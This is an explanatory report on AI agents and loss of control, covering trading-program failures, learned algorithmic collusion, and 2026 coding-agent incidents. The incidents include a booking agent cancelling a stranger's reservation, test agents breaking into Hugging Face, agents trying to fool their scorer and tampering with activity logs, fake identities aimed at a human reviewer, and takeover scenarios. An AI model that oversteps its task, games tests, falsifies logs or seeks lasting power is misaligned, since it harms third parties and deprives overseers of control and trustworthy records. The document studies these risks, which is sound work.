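### How firms and exchanges limit trading programs

The limits on a trading program are mostly amounts of money, rather than a mapped area like a self-driving car's. The firm decides how much capital the program can use, how large a position it can hold and how much it can lose in a day. For many futures, exchanges or regulators also cap the number of contracts one trader can hold.

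The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule in November 2010. The rule requires American brokers to use software that blocks orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or that look like mistakes, before they reach an exchange.

If these checks fail, the exchange can stop trading. In the United States, trading in a single stock pauses for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds. The whole stock market stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13%. If it reaches 20%, the market closes until the next day.

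Programs can be very profitable within these limits. In its 2014 share prospectus, the trading firm Virtu reported only one losing day in 1,238. Its programs had a very narrow task, which was to earn small differences between buying and selling prices over a huge number of trades.

### A crash in minutes and a loss in 45

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures markets, reconstructed this "flash crash" in a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

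Prices were already falling that afternoon because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. It set the program to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time.

This failed because high volume does not always mean that many people want to buy. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then passed them quickly among themselves. If such trading raises volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, a 9% rule raises sales from 900 to 9,000, even with no new buyers who want to keep the contracts. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to what they held.

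At 2:45:28, the futures exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds, which gave other buyers time to arrive, and the price of the futures began to recover. The trouble in individual shares got worse, however, because many firms' programs had shut down automatically when prices moved abnormally. This protected each firm but left almost nobody to buy. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices over 60% away from their values moments earlier, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

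The futures exchange disputed the official account of how much the mutual fund's program had mattered, and in 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulation that they said had contributed to the crash. In either version, a program could help cause the crash without being designed to.

Knight Capital's failure on 1 August 2012 began with an ordinary software update. Knight, one of the largest traders in American shares, had written new code for its order system. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician failed to copy this code to one of eight servers. That server still held a function that Knight hadn't used since 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched that function on.

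The old function split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them out until the order was filled. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the filled shares, without testing whether the old function would still stop. When the market opened, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, which kept sending out smaller orders because it could no longer detect when a customer's order had been filled.

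In about 45 minutes the system made more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too. By the time they stopped the system, Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold short $3.15 billion of others. The company lost more than $460 million and survived only because other firms put in new capital.

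Knight had many limits on paper. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block an order. Its computers sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The market access rule was already in force, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking it. Knight's staff had the authority to turn the system off throughout the 45 minutes, but they didn't know which part of it was faulty.

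### Traders that learned to hold back

The programs of 2010 and 2012 followed instructions that people had written, but Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji (2025) studied programs that learn for themselves in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. They simulated a market in which several traders have some information about an asset's true value, while others trade for unrelated reasons. Each informed trader uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The trader estimates how profitable each possible order is in each situation. It usually places the order with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another, then uses the result to update its estimate for the order it placed.

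The trading programs couldn't communicate, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate. They still learned to trade less aggressively than competing traders would, which brought them higher profits.

An example with invented figures shows why holding back is profitable. Two traders know that a share is worth $12 more than its current price, and each thousand shares they buy in total raises the price by $1. For simplicity, they pay the final price for all their shares.

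| | A buys | B buys | Price rises by | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 | 4,000 | $8.00 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Both hold back | 3,000 | 3,000 | $6.00 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Only B holds back | 4,500 | 3,000 | $7.50 | $20,250 | $13,500 |

Each does better if both hold back, but either can gain $2,250 in one round by buying more. If B notices the unusual price rise and returns to competing for the next two rounds, A gains $2,250 once but loses $2,000 twice, so buying more leaves A worse off. Dou, Goldstein and Ji found that their programs could learn such strategies, in which an unexpected price movement triggers a punishment. These strategies work only when there is little random trading, because otherwise B can't tell whether A caused a price change.

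They also found collusion in noisy markets, caused by a fault in how the programs learn. Suppose a program places a large order that is profitable on average but loses money once through bad luck. The program lowers its estimate of large orders and rarely places them again, so the estimate stays too low. If a large order does well by luck, the program overestimates large orders, but it keeps placing them and soon corrects the estimate. Over time, all the programs place too few large orders, which has the same effect as an agreement to hold back.

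In the example, other investors lose too. The price rises by only $6 of the missing $12 when the traders hold back, compared with $8 when they compete, so other investors learn less from it about what the share is worth. Competition law has trouble with this because it usually requires an agreement, and these programs never made one.

The result comes from a simplified market in which the same programs met an enormous number of times. Real markets have new entrants and many kinds of program, which should make collusion harder to sustain, and the simulations don't establish that it is happening there. They do show that a group of agents can develop a strategy against everyone else's interests even when each agent's only goal is its own profit.

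### Financial authorities on language models that trade

In a February 2025 speech on hypothetical scenarios, US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that agents told to maximise profit might converge on coordinated market manipulation, which could feed bubbles and crashes. He also worried that many firms would use similar models and so buy and sell at the same time.

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, gave a more specific example in *Financial Stability in Focus*. It wrote that a model might learn that market stress gives it more opportunity for profit, and then act to make stress more likely. The model might also manipulate a market without its managers intending or knowing it. This is close to the instrumental convergence argument, although the model would be seeking market stress rather than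 authority over people.

In December 2025, FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, warned in its 2026 oversight report that AI agents may act beyond what their users intended, that their many steps can be hard to trace afterwards, and that badly designed rewards could lead them to harm investors or markets. In January 2026, the British parliament's Treasury Committee complained that the country's financial authorities were taking a wait-and-see approach to AI, and asked for AI-specific stress tests.

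These authorities were describing what might happen, rather than reporting damage by agents built on language models. An experiment gives some support to their concern about information being kept from managers. Apollo Research reported in 2023 that GPT-4, managing a simulated portfolio under pressure to perform, often traded on an illegal tip and then hid the reason from its manager. A traditional trading program could not have done this, since it can't read a tip or write a misleading report.

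### What narrow systems leave untested

People who expect takeover can accept the record of driving and trading without changing their view. Carlsmith had already excluded the self-driving cars of 2021 from his argument, and the program that ruined Knight couldn't detect when it had completed an order. Such systems can't show whether an agent that understands its own situation would resist shutdown.

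The limits companies place on robotaxis may also not carry over to other agents. Waymo worked on its driving system for more than a decade before its limited start in Phoenix. Skorburg contrasts this with language-model agents, which companies release with very broad abilities and much less reliability. On one test of real tax work, the best models were right 78% of the time on a single attempt but right five times in a row only 29% of the time. A company could confine an office agent as tightly as a robotaxi, but much of the appeal of office agents is that they can take on almost any task. The same is true of coding agents, which sometimes exceed their instructions.

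The other reply is that depending on a whole fleet or market is itself a loss of control, however narrow each program is. For driving, the evidence so far is against this. Wuhan managed for four months without its robotaxis because people there could still drive. It would have had much more trouble if most of its taxi, bus and ambulance drivers had left the profession years earlier.

Markets are closer to that point. An exchange can stop trading for a day, but it couldn't easily return the work to people for a month, because firms no longer employ enough traders to do it by hand. Pension funds and lenders also rely on the prices trading programs help set.

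Still, a city can't do without electricity for a month either, and few people would say it has lost control to its power stations. People can also still change the rules the programs trade under. Within three years of the flash crash, American regulators introduced new price bands for individual shares and lowered the thresholds for stopping the whole market. The trading programs had no way to oppose these changes, although the firms that owned them did.

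## What coding agents have done beyond their instructions

Trading programs could only trade, so they had no way to resist new rules, but a coding agent can do almost anything a person can do by typing commands into a computer. In 2026 several coding agents went past the limits of their tasks. The records of those incidents are some of the best evidence on whether useful agents also act against the people they work for.

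### Why code differs from driving

Unlike driving skill, which isn't much use for anything else, coding skill can also be used to break into other people's computers. An agent that repairs a security fault first has to find it and work out what an intruder could do with it. In SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh says that current models are good both at finding bugs for people to fix and at exploiting them.

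AI models have quickly become better at exploiting software flaws. In a test of exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 84% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 only 15.2%, according to *Overview*, a summary of the safety report that Anthropic published with Mythos Preview. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of such abilities. It now offers one underlying model in two forms, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, but organisations have to apply for Mythos 5.2.

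A coding agent's limits are also harder to protect from the agent itself. People enforce a robotaxi's limits with permits, inspectors and tow trucks, and better driving doesn't weaken them. A coding agent's sandbox is a program, and the agent is good at finding faults in programs. Least privilege, which gives an agent only the access its task requires, protects people from such an agent only as long as the software that enforces it works.

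### Agents that help build their successors

Coding agents already write most of the code at some of the companies that make them. At Google, AI's share of new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% a year later and 75% by April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Stan (2026), in *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause*, reported in June that Claude wrote 80% of Anthropic's production code. TechSpot reported that Anthropic's finance chief put the share at "90%-plus". Some leading engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI had already told Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, that AI wrote all of their code.

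The wider industry seems to be well behind Google. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a survey of 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI had written or significantly helped with an average of 42% of their code in 2025. The survey counted help as well as authorship, so its figure isn't quite comparable to Google's.

The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. Suppose a team spends half its time writing code, and AI instantly does 80% of that work while people still choose what to build and judge whether it works. The team saves 40% of its time and works about 1.7 times as fast, or less if people have to check the AI's code. Anthropic has tried to measure more than how much code AI writes. In September 2026 it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as Campbell (2026)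 reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

METR spent 11 weeks that autumn studying how much difference this makes. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, with AI responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

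In this kind of work, an agent's errors can remain after the agent is replaced. It might write a test that the next model has to pass, or part of the program that monitors that model, and a fault in either could let later problems through. Human review is the main protection. But Google also reported finishing a complex software migration six times faster than a year earlier, and at that speed reviewers have less time for each line unless the company hires more of them. People are still needed. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, though it was uncertain.

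### A place in a gym class

In the best-known everyday case of an agent going too far, an Australian man named Andrew asked an agent to book his morning gym classes. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model act as a personal assistant. It found a way around the booking limit and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class, and he asked whether the agent could move him up.

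The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this on the person at the top of the list, and the cancellation went through. It then told Andrew that he had moved from fourth to third. When he asked it to put that person back, it said it couldn't.

ASD (2026), the Australian government's cyber security agency, traces the story to an ABC News report of 10 August 2026. Andrew had described the episode earlier, apparently in April, in a blog post he has since deleted without explanation. A saved copy of the post lacks some details from ABC's story, and an AI-text detector rated the copy as machine-written. Andrew works for a company that sells AI products to businesses, and many readers doubted him for that reason, according to the Australian technology magazine Information Age. The evidence is largely his word and his messages with the agent,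 so the case is better as an illustration than as proof.

If it happened as he described, Andrew asked what was possible, and the agent responded by irreversibly removing a stranger from the list. ASD calls this specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal goal in a way that conflicts with what the user intended. A human assistant would probably have realised that Andrew didn't want the stranger removed, or would at least have asked him first.

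Other people blamed the gym's software. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of information technology, told Information Age that the case was a "textbook alignment failure", but she thought fragile infrastructure was the larger risk. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told the magazine that the latest models from the top companies would usually refuse to behave like this. Nobody has said exactly which model Andrew used. A proper check on cancellations would have prevented the harm regardless of the model, but its absence doesn't explain why the agent tried to cancel a stranger's booking.

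The agent gained very little by this, and nothing for itself. The more serious worry is that many agents could behave this way at once. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) warns that billions of agents could soon act for people, which would multiply the effects of every loophole they learn to use. If everyone on Andrew's waiting list had owned such an agent, the agents might have kept cancelling other people's places until the gym noticed.

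### Two readings of the July incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

*'Warning shots' for AI*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, treats this incident as a warning of worse to come. It describes the incident as the first known case in which a company lost control of its AI so badly that the agents did things that would be a serious felony if a person did them. Hugging Face's emergency response kept the damage small, but a bank or hospital with weaker security might have suffered far more, and companies have already trained more capable systems.

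80,000 Hours has ranked loss of control to AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, so its alarm is unsurprising. Its subtitle, "we are losing control of AI agents", also uses the term loosely, because people could still end the intrusion with tolerable harm. Most of the agents stopped on 12 July, for reasons nobody has explained, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. It is more disturbing that Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI's own systems did not flag it until 19 July.

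*The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the security company Recorded Future, blames the people in charge. It argues that the agents used largely familiar techniques and that most of their roughly 17,600 recovered actions led nowhere, but that they carried out a long operation without human direction, which was new. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. Recorded Future accepts that this may have been necessary but says OpenAI should then have made the outer barriers and the monitoring stricter. On this account, an agent with a badly defined goal and too much access can do serious harm without malice.

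Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the language of revolt an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides more important issues. It has a point, because people use the word "rogue" very broadly. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told PBS that agents may go rogue when they take actions that their instructions don't explicitly include. Every useful agent does that, since nobody lists each file it should open. It would be more informative to ask whether the person in charge would have forbidden the action. By that test, the agents plainly overstepped in July.

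The two readings are more compatible than their headlines suggest. Techdirt also reports in its headline that increasingly concerned researchers want AI development to slow down, and Recorded Future warns that existing controls may not withstand the speed and scale of such agents. Poor governance explains how the agents could get out, but not why they carried on afterward. Better barriers alone wouldn't remove their tendency to carry on.

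### Reduced safeguards and a test score

OpenAI reduced the safeguards to measure the most its models could do. Customers normally use models with the safeguards in place, so the incident is weak evidence about how often a released product would behave this way. The agents also had instructions to hack, so the test is a poor guide to how agents behave when doing ordinary office work.

The test required the agents to hack, but nobody told them to hack Hugging Face. They ran without the safeguards that would normally have stopped them from doing high-risk things, including any hacking. Staying within the task therefore depended on the agents themselves, and they went beyond it. This matters outside laboratories because criminals can remove the safeguards from openly available models.

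Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had intended to steal the answers to the test. Later investigation found, according to 80,000 Hours, that the agents had worked out within hours how to cheat on all their tasks, but then came to believe that the scorer would read their records and catch them. They spent days looking for a way to fool the scorer, and Hugging Face appeared to have the information they needed. About a third of the tasks were impossible by accident, and OpenAI had trained the agents to keep trying.

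This looks much more like the reward-seeking that researchers measured in OpenAI's o3 than like an attempt to gain influence. That is reassuring about the agents' ambitions, but much less reassuring about whether people can supervise them, because the agents also tried to tamper with the logs of their own activity and partly succeeded. Falsified logs are a problem for people who rely on them to catch dangerous behaviour, even if the agent falsified them only for the sake of a test result.

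Impossible tasks don't explain every case. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found agents taking unauthorized actions in its own hacking tests. Scientific American reports that in some runs the agents exceeded their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended. In the most serious run, an agent invented several false identities to persuade a human reviewer to accept malicious code in a public software project. The attempt failed, but it targeted independent human review, the safeguard that Lee expected to work on agents of any intelligence.

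### How often agents cross limits

News reports don't show how common this behaviour is, because they leave out the runs in which nothing happened. Some organisations have published the totals. Holistic AI (2026), a company that sells tools for governing AI, gives figures for AISI's tests and for Anthropic's review of its past evaluations. Anthropic also published a rate for Mythos 5.1, the predecessor of Mythos 5.2, from monitoring the model's work.

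| Who counted | What they counted | How often | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Test runs with at least one unsanctioned action | 10 of 122, or about 8% | Hacking tests with internet access and developers' safeguards off |
| Anthropic | Evaluation runs in which a model got into real organisations' systems | 3 of 141,006, or about 0.002% | Past evaluations of many kinds |
| Anthropic | Responses in which Mythos 5.1 overstepped its limits | Fewer than 0.01% | Monitored work |

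The rates differ by a factor of several thousand, mostly because they measure different things. AISI chose conditions to bring out the behaviour and counted failed attempts. Anthropic's review counted only cases in which a model reached outside systems. None of these rates is an estimate of the chance that a customer's agent will do something harmful.

Even a rate as low as 0.01% would mean 100 oversteps a day if a company's agents produced a million responses a day. Most would probably be trivial, but somebody would have to find the few that weren't.

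A low rate of overstepping in tests can mislead if the model can tell when it is being tested. Barak expects this to become a bigger problem as models grow more aware of their situation. Suppose a model recognises 90% of the scenarios as tests and behaves perfectly in all of them. If it oversteps in 30% of the others, its overall rate is still only 3%. A tester can't tell from that rate alone whether the model has learned to respect limits in general or only when somebody may be watching. Monitoring real work helps because a model has less reason to think it is being tested there, but monitoring can still miss some oversteps.

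### Whether better agents overstep more

*Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 had become better at finding vulnerabilities and was also less likely to escape its sandbox in controlled tests. These latest results from Anthropic don't fit the idea that usefulness itself makes agents overstep, since the most useful models should then have the highest rates of overstepping.

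An earlier generation of models also shows that developers can make a model more capable and better behaved at the same time. Anthropic found that early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took reckless measures to finish difficult tasks, and in rare cases seemed to hide what they had done. But even those versions took unwanted actions less often than the weaker Opus 4.6, and further training reduced the problem.

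The improvement isn't steady. Veiga reported that the later Mythos 5 was one of three Anthropic models that hacked into other organisations during tests. An outside tester caught Mythos 5.1 exploiting a fault in its sandbox to read files it wasn't supposed to see, and Anthropic found it less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. A few models from one company are also a very small sample, and companies that publish such figures may be the ones that work hardest on the problem.

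Capability has a clearer effect on how much harm an agent does when it oversteps. *Overview* points out that lapses can become rarer and still do more harm, because a more capable model can do more. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model lapses a tenth as often, but each lapse does 16 times as much harm on average. Expected harm per task would then rise by 60%. Nobody has measured how fast the harm per lapse is growing, so this example only illustrates why a lower lapse rate doesn't guarantee less harm.

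Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American that machine-learning systems have long found unexpected shortcuts that achieve a goal while violating what their designers intended. When a game-playing program does this, the damage is limited to the game, but a coding agent with internet access can harm another company, which is why governments now worry about the flaw.

### Finishing a task and keeping power

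These records show that some agents will cross a limit to finish a task or raise a score, and sometimes try to hide it, but not that any agent has sought power for longer than its task lasted. The instrumental convergence thesis predicts that agents will get access as a means to an end, but the takeover Carlsmith fears would require agents that keep accumulating power. Such an agent might hold on to a computer after finishing its work, copy itself somewhere safe, or behave well for months to get wider permissions.

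Recorded Future sees no sign of an independent malicious objective in the July incident. Anthropic reports that when Mythos 5.1 overstepped, it was trying to complete the user's task, and that monitoring found no long-term strategic deception. This supports Barak's view that misalignment is mostly bounded, though the evidence would look the same if a model hid a long-term aim well. Independent evidence is also limited. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigated the July incident with six days of supervised access to OpenAI, and their report didn't cover what happened next inside OpenAI's own systems.

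Access can last even after every agent's goal has ended. According to 80,000 Hours, agents in a later test that had not taken part in the attack on Hugging Face came across access keys left behind by the earlier group. They gained control of one of OpenAI's computing clusters, which finally set off the alarm. Even if OpenAI had ended every agent's task on time, it would still have had to find and cancel the keys.

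## What an agent would need to turn useful skills into control of society

No agent is yet known to have tried to keep power after finishing its task. An agent seeking lasting power would have to get it from the people who own the computers, command the armies and run the power stations. Researchers who fear takeover have described how this might happen. In some of their accounts, a very large number of agents could do it through ordinary work, such as programming and trading, without superhuman skill.

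### Hundreds of millions of copies

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, assumes that AI systems everywhere are working together to overthrow humanity. Karnofsky sets aside why they would do this and argues that they could win even if each were only as able as a skilled person working from a computer.

His reason is that training a model takes far more computing than running it. He supposes that training the first such model takes 10^30 arithmetic operations, and that one copy then needs 10^14 operations a second. The computing used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever trained the model could therefore use the same computers to run about 300 million copies for a year. That number equals about 6% of the world's working-age population and is more than 100 times the size of the American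 armed forces, including reserves. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the ones they had.

The total is only as reliable as those two guesses. Models now often reason at length before they act, which takes more computing. If each copy needed 100 times as much computing as Karnofsky supposed, the same computers could run only 3 million copies. That is still more than the staff of almost any organisation, so the exact number matters less than who controls the machines. All the copies would start out on computers that people own and can switch off.

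Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder. The AI systems would need what he calls a headquarters, which is property and computers that are safe from shutdown. They might get one through human allies who legally owned it, or by deceiving the company whose computers they were already using. They would then have to grow strong enough there to make people hesitate to attack. He thinks keeping the number of copies small wouldn't remove the danger, because one escaped system with enough computing power could make more.

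Karnofsky also answers the objection that no one system can dominate if many companies and governments have AI. He argues that this balance fails if the systems side with one another against people. There was some evidence in the summer of 2026 that agents can cooperate without permission. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'*, reports METR's finding that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated, found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. But these agents came from one company and were trying to pass the same kind of test. Karnofsky's scenario requires systems from rival companies, doing unrelated jobs, to side with one another over their owners, and nobody has observed that.

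### Four routes and what they require

The philosopher Skorburg describes four ways AI systems might take over. The requirements in the table are his, and the last column adds the most obvious obstacles.

| Route | What the AI systems would need | What could stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Officials who can't do without them, and a strategy that survives failures and opposition | Other sources of advice, and voters or courts that can remove the officials |
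| The Underground | A criminal enterprise that runs for months or years without getting caught | Police, banks and companies that rent out computers |
| The Turn | A long stretch of good behaviour, then robots that can manage without human supply chains | Tests that reveal hidden aims, and limits on what robots control |
| The Cold War | Every computer on Earth compromised at once | Computers that are offline, or that run different software |

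Skorburg's first impression was that any one of these routes would be enough. In Carlsmith's argument, by contrast, the catastrophe happens only if all six premises are true. If each of the four routes had a 5% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would work would be 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%.

However, the routes aren't independent. All four need the reliability that Skorburg thinks present agents lack, so without it they fail together.

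### When a failed attempt matters

The agent in Skorburg's example succeeds 80% of the time. If its attempts are independent, it has a 41% chance of succeeding four times in a row and a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts. The first figure applies when every attempt must succeed, as for a fugitive who has to pass four checkpoints, and the second applies when one success is enough, as for a thief who tries four doors.

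The calculation that Barak and Edelman applied to training also applies to long plans. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake will complete a 500-step plan in about 0.7% of runs, and a takeover would surely need more steps than that.

People often make mistakes and still finish long projects, because they notice and fix most of them. Suppose an agent makes an error on one step in 100 but repairs nine in ten of its errors. One step in 1,000 then ruins the plan, and the agent completes a 500-step plan in 61% of runs. If it repairs 99 in 100 errors, it completes the plan in 95% of runs. Small improvements in self-correction can therefore make an unreliable agent dependable, even if it makes just as many errors as before.

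A coding agent whose program fails a test can usually try again, but an agent trying to seize power has opponents, and a failed attempt may alert them. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and the agents keep trying until they succeed or until people notice a failure and shut down the effort. If a share *d* of failures leads to a shutdown, the agents' chance of eventual success is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95*d*).

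| Share of failures that lead people to end the effort | Chance that the agents eventually succeed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 84% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 100% | 5% |

The agents are equally skilled in every row, so the results differ only because people respond differently. Running many copies at once helps the agents if catching one copy doesn't lead people to the rest, or if people react too slowly to stop them. One discouraging example is that Hugging Face noticed OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. The same calculation also shows why a takeover that depends on secrecy is harder than a series of burglaries, since a single noticed failure can end the takeover.

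### How reliable agents have been

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues measured whether agents behave the same way when they repeat a task. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Kapoor and Narayanan are two of the best-known sceptics of AI takeover.

The agents did 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants that requires browsing the web and working with files. They also did 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated airline customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, made tools fail at random, and asked the agents how confident they were in their results.

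The consistency score is separate from the success rate. An agent that succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task gets a consistency score of (2*p* − 1)² for that task. Five successes out of five score 1, and so do five failures, because in both cases a user would know what to expect. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04.

Over two years of releases, the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely at all on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. They handled broken tools well, but a harmless rewording of the request could still make some of them fail. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they had more ways to attempt a task.

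The results on confidence are the most directly relevant to whether agents can correct themselves, because an agent that can't tell which of its attempts failed doesn't know when to try again. Newer models were better at estimating how often they succeed overall. On GAIA, though, they were hardly better at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the latest were worse.

The study covers only two sets of tasks, with one kind of scaffolding for each, and stronger models have come out since. It also deals with ordinary mishaps rather than opponents trying to make the agent fail. Rabanser and colleagues don't claim to have measured fitness for a takeover.

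Skorburg cites later tests with similar results. The leading model met every requirement in only 3% of a set of realistic office projects. When a task lacked information that a sensible employee would have asked for, the agents didn't ask, so their success rates fell sharply.

In his tax example, the best models' success rate falls from 78% for one attempt to 29% for five in a row. This is less reassuring than it looks. Five independent attempts would all succeed at the same rate (0.78^5 ≈ 29%), so the errors look random rather than confined to a fixed set of cases that the models can't do. If so, five attempts would include at least one right answer more than 99.9% of the time, and a model that could identify its own right answers would be very reliable without any added tax knowledge.

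Agents can already recognise success in some fields, above all in mathematics and programming, where a proof checker or a test lets them check their work immediately. An intruder also soon finds out whether an attempt to break into a computer has worked, but months may pass before anyone can tell whether a strategy for influencing a government is succeeding. The reliability objection is therefore much stronger against Capture than against the Cold War.

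### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 predictions also bear on Capture. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chance decides much of what happens in politics, so the best human forecasters are already close to the limit of possible accuracy. Barak and Edelman make a similar point about chaotic systems.

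ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares models with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. A forecaster who is always 91% sure, and right 91% of the time, would score about the same as the superforecasters. For GPT-4.5 the equivalent is about 89%.

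The institute's straight-line projection was that models would catch up around November 2026, with a range from late 2025 to early 2028. Models have improved so much since the comparison that the old gap is weak evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. But a tie wouldn't refute it, because they said only that AI wouldn't be meaningfully better. The test also includes economic and weather questions, which a model might answer well without understanding politics.

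The evidence on persuasion is more mixed. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models in conversations about 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that worked best also tended to make models less accurate. However, people lose nothing by changing their opinion in a chat, so the study doesn't test the part of the prediction about self-interest.

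Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. Quiz participants could earn money for correct answers while a persuader steered them towards a right or wrong one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet persuaded more people than human persuaders did, even though the humans also earned money for succeeding. It did better with both right and wrong answers, so the people it misled earned less. This counts only somewhat against the prediction because the human persuaders weren't trained and the sums were small.

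In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Fred Heiding and colleagues (2024) found that about 54% of recipients clicked a link in deceptive emails, whether the emails came from AI or from experts, compared with 12% for ordinary spam. The study had only 101 participants and used older models. A takeover would also require much more of people than clicking a link, such as betraying their country, possibly for years.

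Mass persuasion suits a public election campaign much better than a conspiracy, because anyone who refuses to join a conspiracy can report it. An AI that can hold far more conversations than people can might not need to be more persuasive than they are to recruit human allies. But suppose it wins over 1% of the people it approaches. After 1,000 conversations, it would have ten allies, and 990 people would have refused. If each of them had even a 1% chance of reporting the approach, the chance that nobody did would be about one in 20,000.

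### Taking over the internet

Anthropic's chief executive has warned about the route with the fastest feedback. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face but more capable could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to 12 months, agents might be able to seize the whole internet and hold it through a lasting botnet, and he put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

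A botnet is a network of devices that someone other than their owners controls through malicious software. Criminals have built large botnets without AI agents. The Mirai botnet peaked at more than 600,000 devices in 2016. In March 2026, the US Justice Department and its German and Canadian partners acted against four botnets that together had more than 3 million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and routers. Amodei fears a botnet run by agents that could find new weaknesses and repair the network when defenders attacked it.

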